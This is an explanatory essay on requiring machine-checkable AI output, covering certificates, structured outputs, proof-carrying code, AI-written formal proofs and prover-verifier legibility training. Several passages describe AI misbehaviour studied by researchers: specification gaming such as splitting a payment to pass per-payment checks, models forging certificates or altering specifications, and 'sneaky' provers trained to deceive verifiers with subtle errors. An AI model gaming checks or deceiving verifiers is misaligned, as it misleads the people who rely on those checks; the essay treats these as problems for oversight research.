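# Should AI systems be required to give their output in machine-checkable form?

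## What is machine-checkable output, and who could require it?

Output is machine-checkable if a program, called the checker, can test a stated property of it without trusting the system that wrote it, and accept or reject it on that basis. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, answer in prose by default, and a program can test very little about prose. Developers can instead ask for a record with fixed fields, claims tied to sources, a plan in typed steps, or code with a mathematical proof, each of which a program can test to some degree.

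Machine-checkable output could help users find an AI system's mistakes. The essay *Automation and Validation* argues that an AI that does correct work 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided its users can identify the other 10%. Those errors are hard to spot by eye because a language model's wrong answers tend to look as plausible as its right ones.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

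At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand on a blackboard without speaking. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. The demonstration took an hour, but finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

Cole's factors are a certificate for the claim that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, meaning evidence that anyone can check with far less work than it took to find. People now use AI to find such certificates. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. The company RSA Security had published the number in a list of challenges, because the RSA encryption scheme depends on such numbers being hard to factor. Nobody has to trust Weis or Claude, because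 a computer can check the result in an instant by multiplying the factors.

A reader can do part of the check without a computer. Both factors end in 9, and 9 × 9 = 81, so their product must end in 1, as RSA-896 does. A correct pair must pass this test, but many wrong pairs would too. *Automation and Validation* calls this kind of test a consistency check.

Some results come with no short certificate. When Anthropic's model Mythos found an improved attack while working on the AES cipher, the company's researchers needed hundreds of hours to validate the claim and write the paper, according to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. In other cases a certificate could exist, but nobody has produced one. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. There was no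 public evidence for the claim, though the two factors of a public challenge number of that size would settle the matter at once.

Programmers can also design certificates on purpose. The survey *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, uses that name for algorithms that return, with every answer, an easily checked proof that a bug has not corrupted it. The article *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses the example of sorting a list of numbers. A correct result must be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers of the original list. These requirements form a specification, a precise statement against which a checker tests an output. If the checker tested only the order, a program could pass by returning 1, 2, 3 for every three-number list. So the sorting program also reports where in the original list each number came from, which lets the checker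 test both requirements in a couple of quick passes through the list. The same checker works for every sorting program because it depends only on the specification. It is also short enough for people to prove correct, which is seldom practical for the large programs whose results it checks.

### One invoice in five forms

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The invoice lists €1,200 for paper and €80 for delivery, which add up to €1,280. The purchasing department has approved up to €1,300 for the order.

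The assistant might answer in prose that it has read the invoice, that the amount matches the order, and that it has sent the money. A program can do little with this text except search it for a number. The company could have a second AI model judge the answer. A checker that is itself a trained model is called a verifier, and it can misread the invoice just as the assistant can.

A record is easier to test. The company writes a schema, a rule saying which fields the output must have and what kind of value each may hold. For example, it might require a supplier's name, a currency from a fixed list and an amount that must be a number. Model providers can guarantee that output fits the schema by constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports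 that, on a test of complicated schemas, one model's output fit 93% of the time with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. The same announcement notes that the values inside a valid record can still be wrong. A schema that accepts €1,280 would also accept €12,800 entered by mistake. Comparing the sum of the line amounts with the total would catch that error, but not a wrong account number.

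In the third form, each of the assistant's claims points to a place in the invoice, so "the amount due is €1,280" comes with a reference to the line that holds the total. A program can open the document and confirm that the line exists and contains that figure. It is harder to test whether the line supports the claim, since the figure might be an unpaid balance from last month. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a paper on when machines may make flat assertions in public, also cautions that authenticating a source does not verify that it supports the claim.

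The assistant could also submit a typed plan, which is a list of intended actions in which each input has a declared kind, so that a program can reject forbidden combinations before anything runs. The company might forbid payment to any account number that the assistant copied from an incoming document, and require the one in its own supplier register. A program can enforce that rule without interpreting the invoice, but the check would not show whether the register is up to date or whether the assistant has matched the invoice to the right order.

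Last, the assistant could write a small payment program and attach a formal proof that payments never exceed the approved sum. A proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm this for every invoice the program will ever handle. The proof guarantees only the exact property it states. If that property limits each payment separately, the program may pay €1,280 twice. The program should also take the approved sum of €1,300 from the purchasing department's records and never from the assistant. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, point out that a model can forge a certificate if the checker accepts a value the model supplied. In their system, a language model proposes designs and a fixed program certifies them, computing the certified quantity from fixed inputs. That fixed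 program issued no false certificates in eighty adversarial trials.

None of the five forms shows that the invoice is genuine. If a registered supplier bills the company for paper that never arrived, the record still fits the schema, the cited lines exist, the plan matches its types and the payment stays under the limit. A program can take the missing delivery into account only if someone enters delivery notes, and people can forge those.

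### What makes a checker good

A checker is complete if it accepts correct outputs, and sound if it rejects incorrect ones, including those written to deceive it. A payment checker that rejects a correct invoice because the supplier wrote the total as 1.280,00 is incomplete. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines both properties formally for trained models, but its experiments use approximations because neither models nor people achieve them perfectly.

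The list of required checks can be wrong even when the checker works as intended. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes a verifier that inspects the finished work of AI agents, calls required checks insufficient if an outcome can pass all of them and still fail the task, and over-strict if a good outcome can fail one. The paper also separates facts that can be checked in the agent's log from those that can be checked only in the delivered result. For the invoice, a log entry shows that the assistant called the bank's payment service, but only the bank's records show that the money moved.

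A successful check is meaningful only if the checker, the specification and the machine they run on are all correct. Together, these are called the trusted base. With a mature proof assistant, the main risk is an error in the specification. *Automation and Validation* notes that Rocq has hundreds of PhD-years of work behind it, and that a false result would get through only if the faulty proof happened to exploit an unknown bug. People are far more likely to prove the wrong thing. The essay gives the example of aircraft collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee held only if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

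Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker system can tell whether an output is correct. It differs from explanation, which is an account of how the system reached the output. Kirchner and colleagues point out that either can exist without the other, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

The factoring of RSA-260, a smaller number from the same challenge list, shows that people can check an answer without knowing how it was produced. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits online with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this by division. His method was a mystery, and he mentioned only pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that Lu had tried primes at random and had seemingly used no AI. In fact he had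 used an established factoring method, which took about 4,900 processor-days on graphics processors, with software that Cognition's coding agent Devin had helped to develop and run. The article's mistake didn't affect the result. But people worried about their own encryption needed to know the method, because the danger to larger keys depended on it and they couldn't learn it from the digits.

### Who could require it, and how strictly

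A developer who builds an application on someone else's model can require machine-checkable output. The developer sends a schema, which specifies the output's form, with each request through the provider's programming interface, and the provider enforces it. tianpan.co's *Structured Outputs and Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that every major provider offered such guarantees by April 2026. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* covers the inputs a model passes to software tools as well as its answers, so a developer can also specify the form of the model's actions.

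The company that trains a model can instead influence its output through the rewards used in training. Kirchner and colleagues gave a model higher rewards when its solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct and a smaller model found them convincing. Training of this kind affects everyone who later uses the model, but it only changes what the model tends to write and guarantees nothing about any single answer.

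An operator, the organisation that runs an assistant day to day, can require every payment the assistant makes to pass an automatic check before it reaches the bank. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar check for written answers, which blocks an answer when the evidence against its claims exceeds a threshold. Trained models split the answer into claims and weigh the evidence, so the check's guarantee holds only if they do both correctly.

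Journals and courts decide what they will accept, though they don't control how anyone builds or runs a model. A journal could decline an AI-written proof until a proof assistant has passed it, and a court could refuse a filing if a program cannot match its citations to real cases. Kirchner and colleagues observe that courts already face a demand for legibility, since the public expects judges to support their decisions in clear written opinions. But those opinions are written for human readers, and no program can test their reasoning.

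A legislature could bind all of these parties, but it would have to write one rule for cases it has not seen. It might require companies to file reports in a machine-readable format, or go much further and enact something like the proposal in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*. Under that proposal, a machine speaking in public could present a claim as settled only if it had a certificate for it, and would otherwise have to abstain. In high-stakes domains, outside auditors would have to be able to check the certificate themselves.

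"Require" could mean imposing a hard requirement, offering a reward or attaching a label. A hard requirement blocks output that hasn't passed the check, so an unchecked payment order never reaches the bank. A reward makes checkable output more likely but blocks nothing. A label shows whether the output passed and leaves the decision to the reader. If a supplier sends a correct invoice in handwriting that the checker cannot read, a hard requirement delays the payment, while a label lets a clerk see that the invoice is unchecked and read it. The clerk may, however, have stopped paying attention to labels by then. A hard requirement can also be applied to individual claims. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* includes a procedure that drops the claims that fail, releases the rest and logs what it dropped.

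Whether anyone should impose such a requirement depends on what it does in practice. It may catch errors, lower the system's capability, invite gaming, or do all three. For the invoice, comparing the payment with the total would catch a misplaced decimal point. But the schema may have no field for noting that the supplier's bank details changed last week, which the assistant might have mentioned in a prose answer. And if training has rewarded the assistant for passing a check on each payment, it may learn to split a €2,000 bill into two payments of €1,000. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a specification without achieving its purpose. Estimating the size of each effect requires evidence, and the balance may well differ between a bank transfer and a mathematical proof.

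## How can a proof let us trust code from an untrusted author?

Running someone else's program usually means trusting whoever wrote it. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a way to avoid relying on that trust, called proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes the rules that every program must obey. The author delivers the program with a formal proof that it obeys them, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The author could be a stranger or, today, an AI system, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

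### Packet filters and the safety policy

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which can access all of a computer's memory. Applications sometimes need to run small pieces of code inside it. A packet filter, for example, examines each packet of data arriving over the network and decides whether the application should receive it. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could do great damage there. Kernel designers usually guarded against this by interpreting the filter's instructions one at a time, or by adding checks that ran whenever the filter accessed memory. Both methods slowed the handling of every packet.

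With proof-carrying code, the kernel checks a filter's proof once, when the filter arrives. Necula and Lee wrote several filters in assembly language and tuned them by hand for speed. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without any checks. A filter and its proof together took up at most about a kilobyte. The filters were faster than similar ones made with other techniques.

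A digital signature is simpler than a proof, but it shows only where code came from. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) points out that even trusted people and the compilers they write occasionally make errors, and that trusted people can act maliciously.

The recipient's rules are called the safety policy, which has two parts. The safety rules list the operations a program may carry out and the condition for each, such as reading memory only at permitted addresses. The interface states what will be true when the recipient starts the program and what the program must make true before it finishes.

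A small program then derives a logical formula, the verification condition, from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. Author and recipient both run this step, the author to learn what to prove and the recipient to learn what the proof must establish. Roitzsch (2007), in slides also titled *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, sets out the recipient's side of the work:

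1. Derive the verification condition from the code that arrived.
2. Confirm that the proof ends in exactly that formula.
3. Confirm that the proof assumes only what the policy allows.
4. Confirm that each step of the proof follows from a rule of logic.

All of this is mechanical. Finding the proof can be very hard, but that is the author's job.

The recipient still has to trust the policy and the checker. Linux accepts small kernel programs in a format called BPF, and *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for them that comes with a proof of its own soundness. When its developers fed about 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to an earlier checker, Keel never crashed or hung, but the test exposed five bugs in the earlier checker.

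### A loop that sums an array

Suppose the recipient has an array called a, which holds n numbers, from a[0] to a[n − 1]. An untrusted author offers this program to add them up:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
return s
```

The safety policy's single rule is that the program may read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n. Any other read would reach memory that belongs to something else.

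Because n can be any size, the recipient cannot check the reads one by one. The proof has to cover every pass through the loop at once, which it does with an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the loop's test. The author supplies the invariant i ≥ 0.

To derive the verification condition, the recipient's program works backwards through the loop. The invariant must hold again after the last line, `i := i + 1`, so i + 1 ≥ 0 must hold before it. The line above reads a[i], which adds the policy's requirement that 0 ≤ i < n. Both conditions matter only if the program entered the loop, which it does when i < n. The invariant must also hold at the start, where i is 0. The whole condition is therefore:

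> 0 ≥ 0; and for every i, if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n and i + 1 ≥ 0.

The proof is short. First, 0 ≥ 0 by arithmetic. Next, the assumptions i ≥ 0 and i < n together give 0 ≤ i < n. Finally, adding 1 to a number that is at least 0 gives a number that is at least 0. On a real processor, a number that grows too large can wrap round and become negative, but that cannot happen here because i < n means that i + 1 is at most n, and n fits without wrapping. The checker never runs the loop, so it does the same amount of work whether there are three numbers or three billion.

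Now suppose that somebody changes the test from `i < n` to `i ≤ n`, a common slip. The recipient derives a new condition from the altered code:

> 0 ≥ 0; and for every i, if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n and i + 1 ≥ 0.

The old proof ends in a different formula from the one now required, so the checker rejects it. Nobody can write a new proof from the same invariant either, because the required formula is false. When i equals n, the assumptions hold but i < n does not. With three numbers in the array, the altered program would go on to read a[3], which doesn't exist. No other invariant would help, because the program does break the rule.

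If the program instead starts with `i := 1`, it skips the first number but stays within bounds. The condition now begins with 1 ≥ 0, so the checker rejects the old proof even though the code is safe, and the author has to send a new one. If the program starts with `s := 5`, the condition doesn't change, because `s` doesn't appear in it. The old proof still passes, even though every total comes out 5 too high.

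According to Necula's paper, most tampering with the code or the proof causes the check to fail, and where the check still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. But "safe" means only that the code obeys the policy. To rule out wrong totals, the recipient would have to write a policy that requires the correct total, and the author would need a stronger invariant, namely that i lies between 0 and n and s is the sum of the first i numbers.

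Necula's own example was a little harder. It used hand-optimised assembly code for a DEC Alpha processor to add up a list in which each item was either an integer or a pair of integers. The invariant was that one register held a list of the right type and another held an integer.

### Why so little software came with proofs

For simple policies, a compiler can write the proof itself. It already has the type of every value in the program, and Necula's invariant consisted only of such types. For more complex policies, people had to find the invariants and write the proofs, and few knew how. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the project behind Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, notes that even with an automatic solver, users often have to supply loop invariants and similar annotations. Most software developers have never encountered the logic these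 annotations require.

The best-known example of how much work a proof can take is seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers finished verifying in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. CompCert, a compiler proven to translate C correctly, took about three person-years, according to zoep (2026) in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

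Changing the software creates more work because, as the array program shows, even a harmless edit can invalidate a proof, which someone then has to repair. A bank or an aircraft manufacturer might accept that for a small critical component. For most software, testing took far less work, though it could show only that the program worked on the inputs tested.

### What changed when AI began to write the proofs

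Language models make mistakes, but a mistake in a formal proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called proof writing one of the best uses for language models. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code.

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested how well models could write a program and its proof together from a formal specification, which they call "vericoding" (*A Benchmark for Vericoding*, 2025). They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and let off-the-shelf models try most tasks up to five times, returning the checker's error messages after each failure. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean.

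Much of the difference probably comes from the languages. Dafny and Verus pass each condition to an automatic solver that fills in many steps, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of them. The tasks also differed, since more than half of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages. Some of these needed several functions and a proof that they worked together. On an easier kind of task, where the model was given a Dafny program and only had to get it through the checker, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

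Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, went further and used the checker to train models. A model learns little from a plain pass or fail when nearly every attempt fails, so the researchers gave partial credit for the share of conditions that an attempt proved. They also penalised any attempt that changed the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. On Dafny programs kept out of training, the success rate at writing code and proof together rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The models had no more than 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

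The same researchers trained models on tasks drawn from real changes to widely used Python projects. The typical specification was 117 lines long, compared with 16 for the Dafny programs. Success on held-out tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. But when a model also had to write the actual change to the project, only 72.5% of its changes passed the project's hidden tests, up from 59.6%. The proofs are about a separate Python program that models the required behaviour, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the change itself works.

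Benchmark programs are mostly short, and real systems are a harder test. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes work on CertiRocq, another compiler with proofs of correctness. The paper's author, who works on CertiRocq, had once spent several months on a proof about one stage of it. In February 2026 Claude wrote a comparable proof of 7,800 lines in about four days. The author wrote none of the proof code, but told Claude which part to prove next and explained the reasoning in plain language when it got stuck.

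In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use. Five months later, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reported a result that can be compared with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days with Claude's help. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is well under one person-year.

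The comparison with seL4 is loose because the two kernels differ, as do the theorems about them. In some ways xv6 was harder to verify. Several processors can run its code at once, its developers hadn't designed it for verification, and the proof covers the compiled machine code as well as crashes and power failures. The proof is also far longer than seL4's, at about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof that long would once have been impractical, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read it because Rocq checked it.

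They still designed the overall method, were closely involved in writing the intermediate specifications, and gave the AI agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor. That description is part of the proof's trusted base, so an error in it could have undermined the whole result.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

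Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) presented the largest project of this kind so far. Working with the formal-methods company Theorem, Anthropic's researchers had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for common jobs such as reading a file format.

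The researchers needed a specification for each of the 123 libraries. Writing them by hand would have taken a lot of expert time, so they used existing tests instead. Smith (2026) explains in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it fails. Each library already had a harness, a small test program that passes an input to the library.

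*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper that examines the method, describes how the harness served as the specification, meaning that Claude had to prove the harness could never fail. For many libraries, such a proof rules out more than crashes, because the harness contains its own tests. A harness might compress data, decompress it and report a failure if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the data.

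The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The article also reports that while building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

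The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical one has about 600,000 lines and covers a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Pre-QED* notes that the proofs themselves need essentially no human review, but people need to review the harness, the exact theorem, and the formal model of the processor and operating system.

The main expense has moved from experts' time to computing. *Pre-QED* lists several improvements needed before verification can become as routine as fuzzing, including lowering the cost of the text the model has to generate and reusing proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

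The researchers also tried specifications that didn't come from a harness. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. Such a description can be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and all of the differences were known edge cases.

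The 123 proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, with all of their library code built in. They are also limited to RISC-V processors, while most laptops and servers use other kinds. Each proof is about exact machine code, so compiling the same library for a laptop produces a different program with no proof, although the bug fixes still help.

Other groups are already working on the processor problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. Like Necula, Leip's team verified machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and one method works for programs written in many languages.

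### Properties nobody specified

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. They are glad that AI-written proofs uncover bugs, but don't think a proof produced entirely by AI can yet settle whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification, but is little reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

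The limits of the theorem about xv6 are unusually clear. If a user types `echo hello world`, the theorem allows the system to print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond. Their proof also doesn't establish whether one process can leak data to another.

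The array program has the same gap. Without the line `i := i + 1`, it would read a[0] forever. Every read would be within bounds, so its author could still supply a valid proof. Necula's theorem guarantees the right final state only if the program terminates. A recipient who needs an answer must add termination to the policy, and one who needs it within a second must also add a time limit.

AI can help to write specifications too. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation from May 2026 in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of a set of Lean problems. A stricter test, which compared them with reference specifications, also accepted 81.3%. Most software has no reference specification, so someone has to judge whether the AI's version covers everything that matters.

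Using a test harness as the specification avoids that work, but *Pre-QED* questions whether harnesses suit the purpose. Programmers wrote them to provoke failures in fuzzing and had no reason to describe everything a library should do. A proof about a harness doesn't cover functions the harness never calls. Even a test that looks thorough can miss a library's main purpose. If the harness checks only that decompression restores the original data, a "compressor" that copies its input unchanged will pass, because the harness doesn't require the output to be smaller.

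## Does training a model to be checkable make it less accurate?

A proof assistant can check code because the code and its proof are both in formal languages. A solution in prose has to be checked by a person or another model, and either can miss a mistake. Developers can make checking easier by training a model to write solutions in which mistakes are easy to find. In the best-known experiment, this training worked, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Requiring a particular output format can also reduce accuracy, even without this training, but that is a separate effect. Later experiments suggest that developers can avoid much of the legibility tax, though none tested whether people find the solutions easier to check.

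### A game between a prover and a verifier

The method comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before accepting or rejecting it. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues turned this into a training game for neural networks. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of the game to train language models on grade-school maths problems.

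The prover writes a solution, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores it from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The prover tries to get high scores in both of its roles, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky role is needed because a verifier trained only on honest mistakes may not recognise deliberate ones. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that a verifier can be reliable on reasoning like that in its training data and still fail when somebody edits the reasoning in response to its feedback.

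Kirchner and colleagues define completeness and soundness as follows, where π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score for a solution z:

Completeness means that for every problem x, the prover's solution π(x) is correct and the verifier accepts it, so v(x, π(x)) = 1. Soundness means that for every problem x and every prover π′ in the same model family, the verifier rejects π′(x) if it is incorrect, so v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

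This version of completeness requires the prover to be right every time and the verifier to accept its solutions. Soundness covers only provers from one model family, because the researchers wanted to know whether one system could trust another of a known size and type.

The two models receive different rewards. Let h(x) be the helpful solution and s(x) the sneaky one, and let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier's reward is:

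> R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

E means the average over all problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score equals c. The verifier therefore does best if it gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one. The prover's reward is:

> R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The second input to r is 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning that it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. The function r must give any solution that fits the role a higher reward than any solution that doesn't, whatever their scores. Among solutions that fit the role, it must give higher rewards to those with higher scores.

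Kirchner and colleagues assume that in this game the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then responds as well as it can. Under those rules, a Stackelberg equilibrium is a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. They proved that such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

In the main part of the proof, the verifier can avoid every penalty by scoring perfectly, so its penalty at equilibrium is zero. Neither prover can increase its reward at equilibrium by switching solutions. The helpful prover must therefore always be right, because if it were wrong on some problem, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. The verifier must also give every incorrect solution a zero, because otherwise the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to one that scores above zero.

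This argument assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and so can find every weakness in the verifier. A real model can't do that, and training may end far from an equilibrium. Even if one sneaky prover fails to deceive the verifier, a better one might succeed. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a legibility tax, since the helpful prover at equilibrium is both checkable and always right. The tax is an experimental finding and could depend on the details of the training.

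### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. In each round, the verifier first trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, learning to score the correct one higher. The prover then trained against that verifier until its sneaky solutions scored as high as its helpful ones. The next round started again from the original models but added earlier provers' solutions to the verifier's training data, so the old tricks no longer worked.

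OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the research, gives an example of how the sneaky prover's tricks changed. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, writing 3 × 5 = 15 and then 5 × 15 = 75. All the arithmetic in this solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

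The reward that worked best in practice violated the theorem's first condition. A solution with a below-average score received −1 whether or not it fit the role. A solution with an above-average score received that score if it fit the role and lost the same amount if it didn't. This strongly pushed the prover toward high scores, even if it then fit its role somewhat less well. The researchers also tried a reward that followed the theorem more closely, but the helpful and sneaky solutions then stayed so different in style that a very small model could tell them apart. They think this let the verifier judge solutions by style instead of learning to find mistakes.

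### Judges with 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, and it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from this model, from the starting model and from the helpful provers. The judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each whole solution was valid, with no calculator or scratch paper. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

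According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user most needs to notice a wrong answer. With checkability training, the judges became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's.

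Training the model to be checkable left it less accurate than training it only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable model's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, the checkable model improved half as much as the correctness-only model, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

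How much accuracy is lost depends partly on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues note that stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given them a less accurate but more legible model, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The judges' time limit matters too, since with ten minutes they might have coped much better with long solutions.

All the incorrect solutions in this study were honest mistakes. The evidence on how people handle sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten judges, and the researchers warn that its design may have been flawed. The judges saw solutions from each round in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues took this as a sign that solutions which deceive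 a small verifier also tend to deceive people, but tiredness would have produced the same decline. There is good evidence that this training helps people recognise honest mistakes, but very little about deliberate deception.

### The size of the verifier

The small verifier stands in for people who will have to check work they could not have done themselves. Kirchner and colleagues varied its size, and the game worked much the same way when the verifier's initial training used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's.

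With a verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with a long passage about "useful naming conventions" and ended with the answer that he had paid 385 dollars.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not get harder to deceive from one round to the next. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. However, they had not tuned the training for each size, and the human judgements for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

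Within the range that worked, larger verifiers resisted deception better. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computing power. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until round 4. A developer using this method would therefore have to find a verifier weak enough to force the prover to write clearly but strong enough to follow the writing, and might have to search again for each new prover.

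### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated the loss of accuracy. In their game the prover's working was also its final solution, so having to write clearly could have made it worse at solving the problem. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way was most accurate, and a second could turn its working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee tested this arrangement.

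They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then kept the solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. This called for a new definition of completeness, because nothing the translator does can make a wrong solver right:

> Completeness: for every problem x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.

Under this definition, a model can fail some problems and still be checkable. Kim and Lee also made soundness stricter by requiring the verifier to reject every possible incorrect solution. The original definition covered only incorrect solutions from one model family.

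The verifier's reward has the same form as before. In the translator's reward, the helpful role no longer depends on being correct. It depends on being faithful, which means ending in the same answer as the solver. If w is the solver's working, y the true answer, τ the faithful translator and τ′ the sneaky one, the reward is:

> R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, τ(w)), f(w, τ(w)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, τ′(w, y)), 1 − c(x, τ′(w, y)))]

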